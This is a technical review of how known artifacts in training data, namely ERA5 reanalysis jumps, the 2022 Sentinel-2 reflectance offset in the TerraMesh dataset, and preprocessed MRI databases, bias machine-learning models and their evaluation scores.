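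Christensen and colleagues conclude that GraphCast largely ignored the error, and they see a hint that it could detect surface temperatures that did not fit the air above. The small bias is weak evidence for this, because a model that simply averaged faulty and sound days together would have a similar bias. The jumps are typically about 3 °C, so averaging would produce a warm bias of about 0.2 °C if they affected 7% of the training fields for 06 UTC, and about 0.1 °C if they affected 3.7%, the mean of the four single years in the table.

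In a second test, forecasts that started from a faulty 06 UTC field were 0.15 °C too cold on average by 12 UTC, compared with 0.045 °C for forecasts from sound fields. A starting error of about 3 °C thus changed the forecast by only about 0.1 °C. Even this difference may not come entirely from the faulty field, because the jumps are more common on days with a smaller temperature range, when GraphCast might have a different bias anyway.

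Christensen and colleagues chose the years 2014 to 2016, which lie inside GraphCast's training period, to see how the model behaves on data like those it learned from. The model had therefore trained on these jumps and still did not reproduce them. The tests do not show how it would respond to faulty fields from later years. They also did not include a version of GraphCast trained without the faulty fields, so the link between the error and the 0.14 °C bias is an inference.

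### Jumps between assimilation windows

The Ethiopian error is occasional and local. Other errors in ERA5 recur on a fixed schedule, and a model can learn those more easily.

Most machine-learned weather models forecast in steps of six hours, but many users need hourly values. HourGlass, which ECMWF and the Norwegian Meteorological Institute developed, fills in the hours between two forecast states. ERA5 has values for every hour, which is useful for training such a model, but the values can jump at 09 and 21 UTC without any matching change in the weather. These are the times when one assimilation window ends and the next begins. ECMWF fits each window separately, to a different set of observations, so the two fits may not agree where they meet.

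Clare and colleagues found that a version of HourGlass trained on ERA5 learned these jumps. Two earlier models for filling in hourly weather, both trained on ERA5, also produced jumpy forecasts. Models with six-hour steps cross the same boundaries when they step from 06 to 12 UTC and from 18 to 00 UTC. The jumps are probably less of a problem for them because each one is mixed with six hours of real change.

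To avoid this problem, Clare and colleagues trained on ECMWF's physics-based weather forecasts. A forecast takes in no new observations once it has started, so it has no joins between assimilation windows. From each forecast they kept the 18 consecutive hourly values from 12 to 29 hours after its start, and they allowed no training example to run from one segment into the next. Segments of this length covered every time of day.

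They also tried training on ERA5 first and then on forecasts. The resulting model was about as consistent over time as one trained on forecasts alone, which suggests that the later training removed most of what the model had learned about the jumps. They chose the simpler method of training only on forecasts.

A model trained on forecasts can learn their errors. The training forecasts, from 2016 to 2022, also come from several versions of ECMWF's software, whereas ERA5 uses a single version. These drawbacks probably matter less for HourGlass than for a forecasting model, because HourGlass only connects two states that another model has already predicted.

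*Temporal Subsampling Diminishes Small Spatial Scales in Recurrent Neural Network Emulators* (2023) had already warned that reanalyses jump at the start of each assimilation cycle and may contain inconsistencies from changes in observational coverage. Developers who trained hourly models on ERA5 without allowing for the jumps had either overlooked the problem or accepted it.

ERA5 also has joins that are years apart, because ECMWF assembled it from several production streams covering different periods. The values shift slightly where the streams meet. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026), which describes a model of the atmosphere trained on ERA5, lists four joins within the model's training years, at the start of April 1986, August 1993, January 1994 and January 2000. The developers split the training data at each join so that the model never had to predict the second stream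 from the first, which keeps it from learning the shift as a change in the weather. Any lasting difference between the streams remains in the training data, because the model still trains on the years on both sides.

### Retraining with a corrected stratosphere

A known fault also begins at the January 2000 join. From 2000 to 2006, ERA5 is too cold in the lower stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, mainly because of certain satellite measurements that ECMWF assimilated. ECMWF documented the fault and later published a corrected dataset, ERA5.1, but users of ERA5 have to substitute the corrected years themselves.

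Tao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings*, tested how the correction affects a trained model. The polar vortex is a band of strong westerly winds that circles the Arctic in the stratosphere in winter. During a sudden stratospheric warming, it breaks down within days, and severe cold may follow in North America and Eurasia. Their model, FM-Cast, predicts each day's winds, temperatures and other fields from those of the previous two days, and generates many possible forecasts.

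Tao and colleagues tested FM-Cast on 18 major warmings between 1998 and 2024. They trained three versions, each without the data from one period, and used each version to forecast the warmings in the period left out. The periods were 1998–2004, which had seven of the warmings, 2006–2013, and 2018–2024. They then replaced ERA5 with ERA5.1 for 2000–2006, kept ERA5 for all other years, and retrained from scratch.

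For some events, the retrained model tended to predict a stronger vortex, or a weaker or later breakdown, than the original. Its forecasts were no better overall, and it still had trouble with events in which the vortex barely breaks down.

Tao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. Mixing ERA5 with ERA5.1 may have introduced new jumps into the training data. Each training set also contained only 21 to 23 major warmings, so a small change in the data could alter what the model learned. The experiment tested neither explanation. The first is questionable because the original data already contained a temporary cold bias that ERA5.1 was meant to remove. The mixed record could be smoother or rougher than the original, depending on how well ERA5.1 matches the years around it.

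The experiment's design also made an improvement hard to detect, because its main measure of forecast quality was the wind at 10 hPa, about 30 km up, where ERA5 and ERA5.1 are almost identical. The cold bias is lower down. The first version held out 1998–2004, so the correction changed only 2005 and 2006 in its training data. In the version tested on 2018–2024, the correction changed all seven affected years.

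Some of the differences could also be due to chance. Neural networks start training from random values, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained four copies of a climate model that differed only in these starting values, and one was much less accurate than the other three. Training FM-Cast several times on each version of the stratospheric data would show how much of the change in its forecasts was due to the correction.

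### Breaks in the water vapour record

Water vapour is a harder case because there is no corrected version to compare with. *Global total precipitable water variations and trends during 1958-2021* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2024) looked for changepoints in the total water vapour above each point on the surface, using ERA5 and JRA-55, a Japanese reanalysis. Globally, water vapour rose by 0.66% per decade in ERA5 and 0.88% in JRA-55.

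They tested monthly averages for the oceans, all land, tropical land, North America and the northern polar region. When they found a break, they looked for a known change in the observations within a three-month window. For example, the largest break in JRA-55 came in July 2003, a month after the reanalysis began to use data from new satellite sensors. Most breaks in water vapour came after 1979, when reanalyses began to take in large amounts of satellite data. Of all the water vapour breaks, 62% did not match a known change.

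The 62% is not an estimate of how many artifacts in ERA5 lack documentation. It combines breaks from both reanalyses, and some of the regions overlap, so one event could count more than once. An unmatched break may also be a real change in the climate. Menne and colleagues could separate changes at a US weather station from changes in the climate by comparing the station with its neighbours. Wan and colleagues tested each regional average on its own, so a sudden natural change, such as a strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), could look like a break. Some matches may be coincidences, since observing systems change often.

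ERA5 had no significant breaks over tropical land or the northern polar region, and JRA-55 had none over the oceans. Adjusting for the breaks found elsewhere changed the long-term trends only slightly. Wan and colleagues still advise against using the adjusted series for trends unless metadata confirm the breaks, because if a break reflects a real change in the climate, adjusting for it would remove that change.

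Satellite records do not settle which trend is right. Over the tropical oceans from 2003 to 2021, water vapour rose by 1.6% per decade in ERA5 and 1.9% in JRA-55, compared with 1.1% in the record from a series of microwave satellite sensors and 0.05% in the record from an infrared sensor called AIRS. The microwave record is closer to the reanalyses, but both reanalyses use data from those microwave sensors, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

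### Whether climate emulators reproduce the breaks

A false jump in the water vapour record matters little to a model that forecasts the next ten days, but it could matter more to a climate emulator, a trained model that simulates the atmosphere for decades. One such emulator, ACE2 from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, uses the current state of the atmosphere and the observed sea temperature, sea ice and carbon dioxide (CO₂) level to predict the atmosphere's state six hours later. Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran it for 81 simulated years, starting in January 1940. The simulated temperature and water vapour closely followed the long-term rise of both in ERA5.

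This does not show that the model copied the breaks. Watt-Meyer and colleagues attribute the trends largely to the rising sea temperatures they supplied, and a warmer sea does make the air moister. They also knew that ERA5 is less reliable in its early decades. Although the training data went back to 1940, they calculated the statistics for scaling the data only from 1990–2020, which they considered the most reliable years.

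ACE2 has no input that records which satellites were operating, but it could have learned the breaks indirectly from CO₂. The CO₂ level rose almost continuously over these decades, so it indicates the approximate year. If ERA5 became moister when a new satellite began operating, the model could have linked the extra moisture to the CO₂ level at the time.

There is evidence that such models misuse CO₂ in a similar way. *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of ACE2 and its successor, ACE2.5, with CO₂ fixed at its 1940 level while the sea warmed as observed. The warming from 1980 to 2019 fell to about half of ERA5's. That reduction is too large to be physical, because a warmer ocean should warm the land even if CO₂ stays constant. The paper concludes that the models use CO₂ as a shortcut for warming over land.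 Because the experiment concerned temperature, it is only indirect evidence about breaks in water vapour.

According to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026), the eight models in AIMIP, an international comparison of climate emulators, do not use CO₂ because of concerns about overfitting. These models also train only on 1979–2014, which excludes the start of large-scale satellite data but includes later changes in satellites.

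If an emulator fails to copy a break in ERA5, its output should show a lasting difference from ERA5 that starts or ends at the break. McGibbon and colleagues report lasting differences in water vapour. ACE2.5 is slightly too dry through most of the 1970s and 1980s, and ACE2 is slightly too moist from 1992 to 2009. But if a break in ERA5 were the only cause, the two models should differ from ERA5 in the same years. ACE2's moist period also largely coincides with 1996–2010, which its developers kept out of training, so ACE2 may have been less accurate in years it was not trained on.

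The usual scoring of emulators against ERA5 cannot show whether the trends they learned from it are real. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) treats ERA5 as the truth, while acknowledging that observations only poorly constrain its precipitation and some of its climate trends. An emulator that copied a false trend from ERA5 would therefore score better than one that did not. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) also uses ERA5's trends as its standard, and tests whether they fall within the range that physics-based models produce. If an emulator matched ERA5 where those models did not, it might have learned either something real that they lack or an artifact in ERA5.

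A model's score can depend on which copy of ERA5 it is compared with. For ACE2.5, the developers changed how they converted ERA5 to a coarser grid, because the old method added noise to the surface pressure. The same storm-detection software then found 65.4 tropical cyclones a year in the new copy, compared with 51.0 in the old one. ACE2, which was trained on the old copy, produces 66.2 a year. That is 30% more than in its training data, but it would look almost perfect against the new copy. McGibbon and colleagues documented the change and scored each model against the copy it was trained on.

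A more direct test of the breaks would compare two versions of ACE2 that Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained, one on ERA5 and the other on the output of a physics-based climate model. The climate simulation used observed sea temperatures and CO₂ but assimilated no weather observations, so new satellites could not have caused breaks in its water vapour. If only the ERA5 version produced a step at the date of a known satellite change, the step would probably come from the reanalysis.

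## The 2022 change in Sentinel-2 image values and a pretraining dataset

Wan and colleagues could match only 38% of the breaks in their water vapour series to a known change. By contrast, the European Space Agency (ESA) announced in advance the date, size and cause of a break in the images from its Sentinel-2 satellites, but a large dataset for training foundation models still handles it inconsistently.

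### What baseline 04.00 changed

Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same place about every five days and record 13 bands of visible and infrared light. ESA publishes the images as reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that comes back, at two levels. Level-1C gives the reflectance as seen from above the atmosphere, and Level-2A estimates the reflectance at the ground. Until 2022, ESA multiplied reflectance by 10,000 and stored it as a whole number, so 0.04 became 400. A stored 0 meant there was no data.

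This scheme could not store negative values. True reflectance is never negative, but the correction for the atmosphere sometimes subtracts too much light, which gives dark water values slightly below zero. ESA's software clipped these values to the bottom of the scale, which lost information and made averages over dark surfaces slightly too high.

On 25 January 2022, ESA switched to processing baseline 04.00. A baseline is a numbered configuration of the processing software, and ESA's *Processing Baseline* lists what each one changed. From 04.00 onwards, the software adds 1,000 to every stored value except the 0 for missing data. On an ESA user forum, GSiesto, in *Changes in band data after 25 Jan 2022*, reported that blue-band values had risen by about 0.1, and quoted ESA's formula for reading the new images:

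reflectance = (stored value + offset) / 10,000

The offset is −1,000, and ESA records it in each image's metadata. Images from earlier baselines have no offset, so users only divide by 10,000.

ESA documented the change well. Its *Sentinel 2 L2A Data Quality Report* (2022) gave the date three weeks in advance. An announcement that a user copied into *Sentinel 2 product upgrade integration* (2024) warned of "a high risk they could affect processing streams".

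### One pixel read four ways

A pixel of dense vegetation might have a reflectance of 0.04 in red light and 0.30 in the near infrared. An old image stores these as 400 and 3,000, and a new one as 1,400 and 4,000. The usual vegetation index, NDVI, is (*N* − *R*)/(*N* + *R*), where *N* is the near-infrared reflectance and *R* the red.

| Image and correction | Red | Near infrared | NDVI |
|---|---|---|---|
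| Old image, no offset needed | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| New image, offset applied once | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| New image, offset omitted | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| New image, offset applied twice | −0.06 | 0.20 | 1.86 |

An error *c* added to both bands cancels in the difference but not in the sum, so the index becomes (*N* − *R*)/(*N* + *R* + 2*c*). Ignoring the offset makes *c* equal to 0.1, and the vegetation looks much sparser than it is. A series that crosses January 2022 would show a sudden loss of greenness.

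Applying the offset twice makes *c* equal to −0.1. The index then exceeds 1, which is impossible for a real surface and should be easy to notice. But some software sets negative reflectances to zero before it calculates the index. In this example, that would change the index from 1.86 to 1, which could be mistaken for very dense vegetation.

### Harmonised copies and reprocessed scenes

Users can easily make either mistake because platforms distribute the images both with and without harmonisation, which means adjusting data from different instruments, sites or software versions so that users can compare them. Google Earth Engine, a service for analysing satellite images, offers Level-1C images in two collections, S2 and S2_HARMONIZED. Google says the second shifts images from baseline 04.00 or later into the range of the older ones. Level-2A images also come in two collections, S2_SR and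 S2_SR_HARMONIZED. Google describes S2_SR as superseded, but it still contained new images in March 2026. A script that subtracts 1,000 from new images correctly adjusts those in S2_SR but shifts those in S2_SR_HARMONIZED a second time.

The same risk exists with Sentinel-2 images redistributed by the company Element 84. In *Offset applying on Element84 products*, a user of an image-reading library asks why the code for its next release no longer seems to check the baseline before applying the offset. The new code seemed to apply the offset to every product, including images that Element 84 had already corrected.

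Whether an image has the offset depends on its baseline, and so on when ESA processed it, which means the date the satellite took it is not a reliable guide. ESA has been reprocessing its older images as Collection-1, which uses baselines later than 04.00, so the new copies of old scenes have the offset too. *Harmonizing Landsat and Sentinel* (s6pubrue, 2025) quotes ESA's plan for Collection-1 to include everything from the first launch in 2015 to 13 December 2023.

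ESA reported in 2025 that the reprocessing campaign was complete, but other platforms do not necessarily hold the new copies. In February 2025, s6pubrue found that Earth Engine's copy of a scene from January 2016 still had baseline 02.01. Terrascope's *Sentinel-2 archive reprocessing* describes a months-long effort to rebuild the platform's products, including its vegetation index, from Collection-1. The copies can differ in position as well as brightness. In *Processing API bug*, identical requests to two platforms returned images offset by one pixel, and support staff thought reprocessing was the most likely reason.

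### The audit of TerraMesh

*TerraMesh* (Blumenstiel, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about nine million samples. Each sample combines Sentinel-2 images with radar, elevation, land cover and other data for the same place. *TerraMind* (2025) presents a foundation model for satellite data. All versions of the model were trained on TerraMesh or part of it.

Most of the Sentinel-2 images in TerraMesh come from a collection called Major TOM. According to *Major TOM* (2024), its pixel values are exactly those in ESA's products. The remaining images come from *SSL4EO-S12 v1.1* (Blumenstiel, Ait Ali Braham and colleagues, 2025), a smaller dataset built from Earth Engine images taken between 2019 and 2021. Its values typically run from 0 to 10,000, which suggests they have no offset.

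Two versions of the TerraMesh paper describe opposite corrections. In one, the team added an offset of 1,000 to images from before 2022, giving typical values of 1,000 to 11,000. In an updated version, the team removed the offset from images taken after the change, giving a range of 0 to 10,000. Either method would produce consistent data if all the earlier images lacked the offset and all the later ones had it.

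In *Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh*, Nils Lehmann, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, checked the published data. He did so because the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fluctuated in a regular pattern, and performance on another Sentinel-2 dataset was unexpectedly poor. A histogram of the raw values then showed a spike near −1,000, far below the stated minimum of 0.

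Lehmann plotted the lowest value in each image against its date, using a sample from the first 25 training files and all the validation files. The minimums clustered around 0 until 24 January 2022, then abruptly began reaching as low as −1,000. The average of every band was also 722 to 966 units lower after the change.

### Which images carry the error

Lehmann concluded that nobody had harmonised the two groups of images. But ESA's change raised the stored values, and −1,000 is the number users add to correct for this when they read the images. If the team had left the images as ESA supplied them, the later values would be about 1,000 higher than the earlier ones, not lower.

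The lower values in the later images suggest that someone subtracted the offset twice, perhaps because a platform had already removed it. This is an inference, and the audit's figures are evidence against it. Missing pixels have a stored value of 0, so one subtraction moves them to −1,000, where the spike is. A second would move them to −2,000, unless the software had reset negative values to zero after the first.

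The band averages suggest that the earlier images are the faulty ones. IBM's *terramesh.py* (2025), the code for loading the dataset, includes overall averages for each band. The audit discusses Level-2A images, but the figures in its table match IBM's Level-1C averages, and only if the row for band 11 actually describes band 10. In band 10, water vapour absorbs almost all the light that would otherwise reach the ground and return, so the images show little except high clouds and reflectance is normally close to zero. The later images average 37.9 units, or a reflectance of 0.004, which is plausible. The earlier ones average 791.8, or 0.079, which is far too high.

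If a share *p* of the earlier images are 1,000 units too high in this band and the two groups are otherwise alike, the groups' averages should differ by 1,000*p*. The actual difference is 753.9, so *p* would be about 0.754. Mixing shifted and unshifted images would also spread out the earlier values. The later images have a standard deviation of 103.2, so the earlier ones should have one of √(1,000² × 0.754 × 0.246 + 103.2²), or about 443, which is close to the 442.8 reported in the audit.

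The lowest values in band 1, 635 before the change and 619 after it, also fit this explanation. Air scatters so much light at this short wavelength that even dark surfaces look fairly bright from space. A second subtraction should have pushed the later minimum well below zero. The minimum of 635 before the change also means that some of the earlier images do not have the extra 1,000.

About three quarters of the earlier images in the audit's sample therefore probably still have the offset. Reprocessing may be the reason, since ESA had started reprocessing old scenes for Collection-1 before Major TOM appeared in 2024. If Major TOM included reprocessed scenes, a correction based on scene date would have missed them. Nobody has confirmed this, but it could be checked from the processing baseline of each source image. The TerraMesh team has made no known public reply to the audit. ESA had documented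 the change, and whichever images are wrong, the likely cause is a misapplied correction.

### The proposed fix

Lehmann's fix adds 1,000 to the values in every image from 24 January 2022 onwards, limits the results to between 0 and 10,000, and recalculates the averages and standard deviations that developers use to scale the data. If the earlier images are the faulty ones, the later images would then match most of them, but their reflectance would be 0.1 too high. The quarter of the earlier images that are correct would still be 1,000 units lower than the rest. The upper limit would also erase differences among clouds and snowfields with a true reflectance above 0.9. Subtracting 1,000 only from the images that still have the offset would avoid these problems.

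Users of TerraMesh can also subtract the offset a second time. Blumenstiel and colleagues' sample code for calculating the vegetation index subtracts 1,000 by default. This is correct for data in the 1,000 to 11,000 range, but wrong if the offset has already been removed.

### Effects on trained models

An inconsistency of 1,000 units is large enough for a model to detect. Developers usually subtract a band's average from each value and divide the result by the band's standard deviation. IBM's standard deviations for the Level-2A bands range from about 1,340 to 2,160, so the extra 1,000 units shift a model's inputs by roughly 0.5 to 0.75 standard deviations.

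In the audit, Lehmann hypothesised that TerraMind may perform differently on images from before and after 2022, and that fine-tuning it on unharmonised images may give poorer results, but did not test either idea. Lehmann also assumed that TerraMind's developers scaled their data with the published statistics, and the two accounts in the TerraMesh paper leave it unclear which values the model learned from.

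A test of the fix on a different model gave mixed results. In *EO-VAE*, Lehmann, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress and rebuild satellite images, once with the published TerraMesh data and once with the fix. With the fix, the score for rebuilt Level-2A images fell from 42.80 to 37.58 decibels, where higher is better. But the score rose from 21.60 to 22.17 when they used the compressed images to sharpen low-resolution pictures from another dataset. They concluded that the fix made no statistically significant difference, but they reported no repeated training runs, measure of spread or significance test.

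The drop from 42.80 to 37.58 does not show that the fix did harm. Scores for radar images also fell, from 37.23 to 35.22, although the fix leaves the radar data unchanged. The same network handles both kinds of image, so changing the optical data could have affected the radar scores, but chance differences between training runs could also explain their fall. The new scaling also makes the optical scores harder to compare. If the fix left some of the earlier images inconsistent with the rest, the experiment did not test fully consistent data.

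Blumenstiel and colleagues trained a second version of TerraMind using only the places in SSL4EO-S12, where all the images predate the change. Across six mapping tasks, its average score for overlap between predicted and true areas was 65.42%, compared with 66.58% for the full version. If the full version learned from inconsistent values, the extra data outweighed any harm. The comparison cannot measure that harm, because the second version was also trained on fewer places and fewer types of data.

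Blumenstiel and colleagues also tried two older models on newer images to generate extra maps for TerraMesh. One, which classifies land cover, was trained on images from 2019, and the other, which estimates tree height, on images from 2020. The models produced many errors, such as snow in deserts and negative tree heights. The team found large differences in reflectance between the original training images and versions from newer processing, and suspected that these contributed to the errors. But adding a fixed offset or rescaling the values did not reduce the errors, so the 1,000-unit offset cannot fully explain them. A cloud-detection model called SEnSeI v2 worked well on images from all years and sources, possibly because it was trained on varied cloud datasets.

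## MRI databases that had already been processed

Many public databases of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans hold images that software has already filtered, enlarged or compressed, often with no description of these steps, whereas ESA told users exactly how it had changed its satellite images. The MRI images suit the purposes their owners released them for, such as outlining organs or tumours, but they cause problems when researchers use them to test methods for turning a scanner's measurements into images.

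### What an MRI scanner records

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies rather than pixels. Each measurement captures one frequency, a pattern of stripes with a particular spacing and direction, across the whole slice of the body. The *MRI acquisition and reconstruction cookbook* explains that the signal is the Fourier transform of the tissue's magnetisation, weighted by the sensitivity of the receiving coil. The grid of measurements is called k-space. Its centre holds the broad shapes and its outer parts hold the fine detail. An inverse Fourier transform turns a complete k-space into an image.

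Filling k-space takes time, so scanners often skip part of it. At an acceleration factor of 4, a scanner measures about a quarter of the values. A simple inverse transform would then give a blurred image or one with overlapping ghost copies, and a reconstruction method has to work out what is missing. Many methods look for the image *x* that minimises

½‖*Ex* − *y*‖² + *λg*(*x*)

Here *y* is the set of measurements, *E* converts an image into the measurements a scanner would have made of it, and *g*(*x*) is large for images that do not look like real scans. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

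Developers usually test a reconstruction method by retrospective undersampling. They take a complete k-space dataset, delete most of it, reconstruct an image from the rest, and compare that image with the one from the complete dataset.

### From a finished image back to k-space

This test needs raw k-space data, which few databases offer. Researchers therefore sometimes download finished images, apply a Fourier transform and treat the result as if a scanner had measured it. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) uses its title phrase for published studies whose results are biased by this practice. Efrat Shimron, the lead author, told the Cockrell School of Engineering at the University of Texas that newcomers may not know the files are often preprocessed.

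Scanner software commonly pads the measured k-space with zeros before the inverse transform, which gives the image more pixels but no new detail. Many commercial scanners do this by default, often with a padding factor of 2. The software then combines the images from several coils by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Each k-space value is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase, but the combined image keeps only magnitudes.

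Because the combining step is nonlinear, a Fourier transform of the finished image gives non-zero values even where the padding was. The synthetic k-space looks fully measured, but the values surrounding the true data in the middle are artificial.

Most sampling patterns favour the centre of k-space, so after padding they cover far more of the true data than the reported acceleration suggests. Shimron and colleagues generated patterns that sampled 17% of the padded k-space, an acceleration of about 6. With 2× padding, a pattern that strongly favoured the centre covered 38% of the true data, so the real acceleration was only 2.6. If the padding doubles both height and width, the true data fill a quarter of the grid, and that quarter receives 0.38 × 0.25 / 0.17, or 56%, of the samples. A pattern that weakly favoured the centre covered 24% of the true data.

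### The zero-padding experiment

To measure the effect on test scores, Shimron and colleagues took raw knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection from New York University, and made five versions of them with different amounts of padding. They tuned, trained and tested three reconstruction methods on each version separately. The test set had 122 slices from seven people.

Compressed sensing assumes that wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns, can describe an image with only a few non-zero values. Dictionary learning builds its own set of typical patches from the scan it is reconstructing. The third method, MoDL, is a neural network trained on many examples.

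The table shows the average error at an acceleration of 4. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the reconstruction and the reference image, scaled to the image.

| Method | Sampling of the centre | Error, no padding | Error, 2× padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | Weakly favoured | 0.0131 | 0.0098 | −26% |
| Compressed sensing | Strongly favoured | 0.0119 | 0.0079 | −34% |
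| Dictionary learning | Weakly favoured | 0.0167 | 0.0106 | −37% |
| Dictionary learning | Strongly favoured | 0.0138 | 0.0080 | −42% |
| Neural network | Weakly favoured | 0.0131 | 0.0081 | −38% |
| Neural network | Strongly favoured | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | −41% |

The errors fell steadily as the padding increased, although the methods had not improved. A second score, which measures structural similarity, rose by 3% to 6%.

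Some researchers argue that processed data are good enough for ranking methods, since the processing helps every method equally. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be useful, but point out that acceleration factors are absolute numbers that people compare across papers, so a careful team working with raw data may look uncompetitive. Their results also weaken the argument about ranking. When sampling weakly favours the centre of k-space, compressed sensing and the neural network tie on unpadded data, but on padded data the network's error is 17% lower than compressed sensing's.

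Even the unpadded images in this experiment contained only magnitudes. The k-space of such an image is symmetric, so one half determines the other, which makes reconstruction easier. The table therefore isolates the effect of padding and probably understates the gap between synthetic and raw data.

### The compression experiment

The second experiment used unpadded images saved as JPEG files, at the usual default quality of 75 and at the lower qualities of 50 and 20. JPEG compression simplifies an image by discarding fine variation. Compressed sensing searches for simple images, and the other two methods also exploit regularities, so all three recover compressed images more easily.

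At quality 20, the error was 15% to 67% lower than without compression, depending on the method and the acceleration. It fell most for compressed sensing at an acceleration of 2, from 0.0091 to 0.0030. (The abstract gives the largest artificial improvement as 48%, which does not cover this case.) For the neural network, the error fell by 44% at an acceleration of 2 and by 36% at 4.

The images looked worse as compression increased. At the default quality, the damage was hard to see, yet in one example the network's error was 30% lower than for the uncompressed version.

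### Why the test scores hide the processing

Let *m* be the image from the original measurements, *P*(*m*) the processed image in the database and *x̂* the reconstruction. The error that matters is

*x̂* − *m* = [*x̂* − *P*(*m*)] + [*P*(*m*) − *m*]

The test measures only the first bracket because the database does not contain *m*. Detail that compression removed belongs to the second bracket, so a method could score perfectly without recovering any of it.

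Padding, by contrast, removes nothing from the reference image, but it makes the sampling look sparser than it is, so the method solves an easier problem than its developers report. A grouped split reveals neither fault, because both are shared by the whole archive.

Shimron and colleagues could check the scores because they had the raw data. They took networks trained on processed images and tested them on both the processed and unprocessed versions of the same scans. The network trained on 2× padded data performed 47% worse on unpadded data. Its images were blurrier, and some details of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, were barely visible.

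The 47% reflects both the harm done by training on padded data and the greater difficulty of unpadded data for any network. In the strongly favoured case, a network trained and tested on unpadded data had an error of 0.0114, against 0.0068 for one trained and tested on padded data. To measure the harm from padded training data alone, one would compare networks trained on padded and unpadded data, with both tested on unpadded scans.

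Shimron and colleagues measured the bias under controlled conditions, but they did not count the published studies it affected, so its frequency there is an inference. They found signs of padding in example images from two well-known brain databases, IXI and the Human Connectome Project, and had noticed the practice while reviewing papers. They advise researchers to look for padding in k-space and crop it, though cropping cannot restore what compression removed. They also ask database curators to describe every processing step.

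### Raw data with filled-in measurements

Researchers who download k-space instead of images may still get processed data. Clinical scanners often use parallel imaging, measuring only some lines of k-space and calculating the others from differences between the coils. The completed k-space may then appear in a database as fully sampled.

In *Parallel Imaging Reconstruction in Public Datasets Biases Downstream Analysis* (2024), Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir simulated an already processed database using brain slices from 300 fastMRI subjects. They kept every second or every fourth line of the raw data, filled in the rest with a standard method and used the result as the reference for a second round of undersampling. The reconstruction errors were unrealistically low and fell to zero when the two sampling patterns matched.

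A later paper, *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2025), explains the zero for linear methods. Let *W*(*A*, *B*) be the weights that calculate the values at points *B* from measurements at points *A*. The reported error depends on the difference between two routes from the scanner's measurements to a full k-space:

Δ*W* = *W*(scan, test) *W*(test, all) − *W*(scan, all)

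If the test keeps exactly the points that the scanner measured, the first step changes nothing, so the two routes are identical and the error is zero even if the filled-in values are wrong. For other choices of points, the paper derives an upper limit on the error. This limit correctly predicted where errors appeared in a small simulated scan, but it does not cover neural networks and takes too long to calculate for most full-size images.

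The filling-in is sometimes disclosed. The documentation for SKM-TEA, a knee dataset from 2021, states that its k-space came from scans at twofold acceleration, so a user who treats it as fully measured has overlooked a documented step. That disclosure predates the 2022 study, and it is unclear whether databases of finished images now describe their processing any better.

Raw collections have grown since 2022. In *MosaicMRI*, Arguello, Tinaz and colleagues (2026) released 3,150 volumes of the spine, joints and other parts of the skeleton, with acquisition metadata. They describe the k-space as fully sampled. Nearly all the data come from one scanner, so the collection alone is of little use for testing a method across many machines.

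Arguello and colleagues also list 12 earlier collections of raw data from scans of the brain, heart, prostate, breast, knee and other body parts. The list gives the scanner maker, field strength and number of coils for each, but not whether the k-space was fully measured. It includes SKM-TEA and the brain collection AHEAD, which were both scanned at twofold acceleration.

### When deleting measurements is not the same as skipping them

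Even with a complete set of measurements, deleting some of them can be a poor way to simulate a faster scan. Each measurement disturbs the tissue's magnetisation, so in many types of scan the signal depends on what the scanner measured before. Skipping measurements during the scan therefore changes the remaining ones, and deleting them afterwards does not reproduce that change.

*Death by Retrospective Undersampling* (Rajput, Weinmueller and colleagues, 2024) compared scans that had some measurements deleted afterwards with scans that skipped them from the start, both simulated at fivefold acceleration. A network trained on the first kind had an error of 0.0035 on test scans of that kind and 0.0144, about four times as high, on the second. Training on data with the correct signal changes largely solved the problem. The study used one type of scan and simulated brains, with only two in the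 test set, so the size of the effect on patients is uncertain. The fault comes from the test procedure, not the archive, so cleaner archives would not remove it.

### Training on processed images and testing on raw data

In several later studies, models trained on images without raw data still performed well on measured k-space. These results do not contradict the 2022 findings, because the test data had not gone through the same processing as the training data.

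In *Synthesizing Complex-Valued Multicoil MRI Data from Magnitude-Only Images* (2023), Deveshwar, Rajagopal and colleagues, including Shimron, used a neural network to generate the missing phase. At accelerations of 4 and 6, reconstruction networks trained on the synthetic data did about as well on real scans as networks trained on real data, and at 8 and 10 they did somewhat worse. The magnitude images came from fastMRI, so the experiment tested the loss of phase but not padding or compression.

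Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative priors for MRI reconstruction trained from magnitude-only images using phase augmentation*, trained models of what brain images look like, for use as the term *g*(*x*) in reconstruction. Models trained on magnitudes alone gave worse results than those trained on complex-valued images. The researchers then trained a generator on about 1,000 complex images and used it to add phase to some 80,000 magnitude images, which made an existing database usable. However, one comparison of large and small training sets lacked an independent standard, because the reference image was itself reconstructed from undersampled data with the model under test.

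Training data for MRI reconstruction may not need to show anatomy. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction*, Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated k-space from ordinary photographs, with random coils and realistic noise. They trained one model on these data alone and another on a mixture that included real brain scans. Both outperformed all the competing methods on eight benchmarks that differed from the real training scans.

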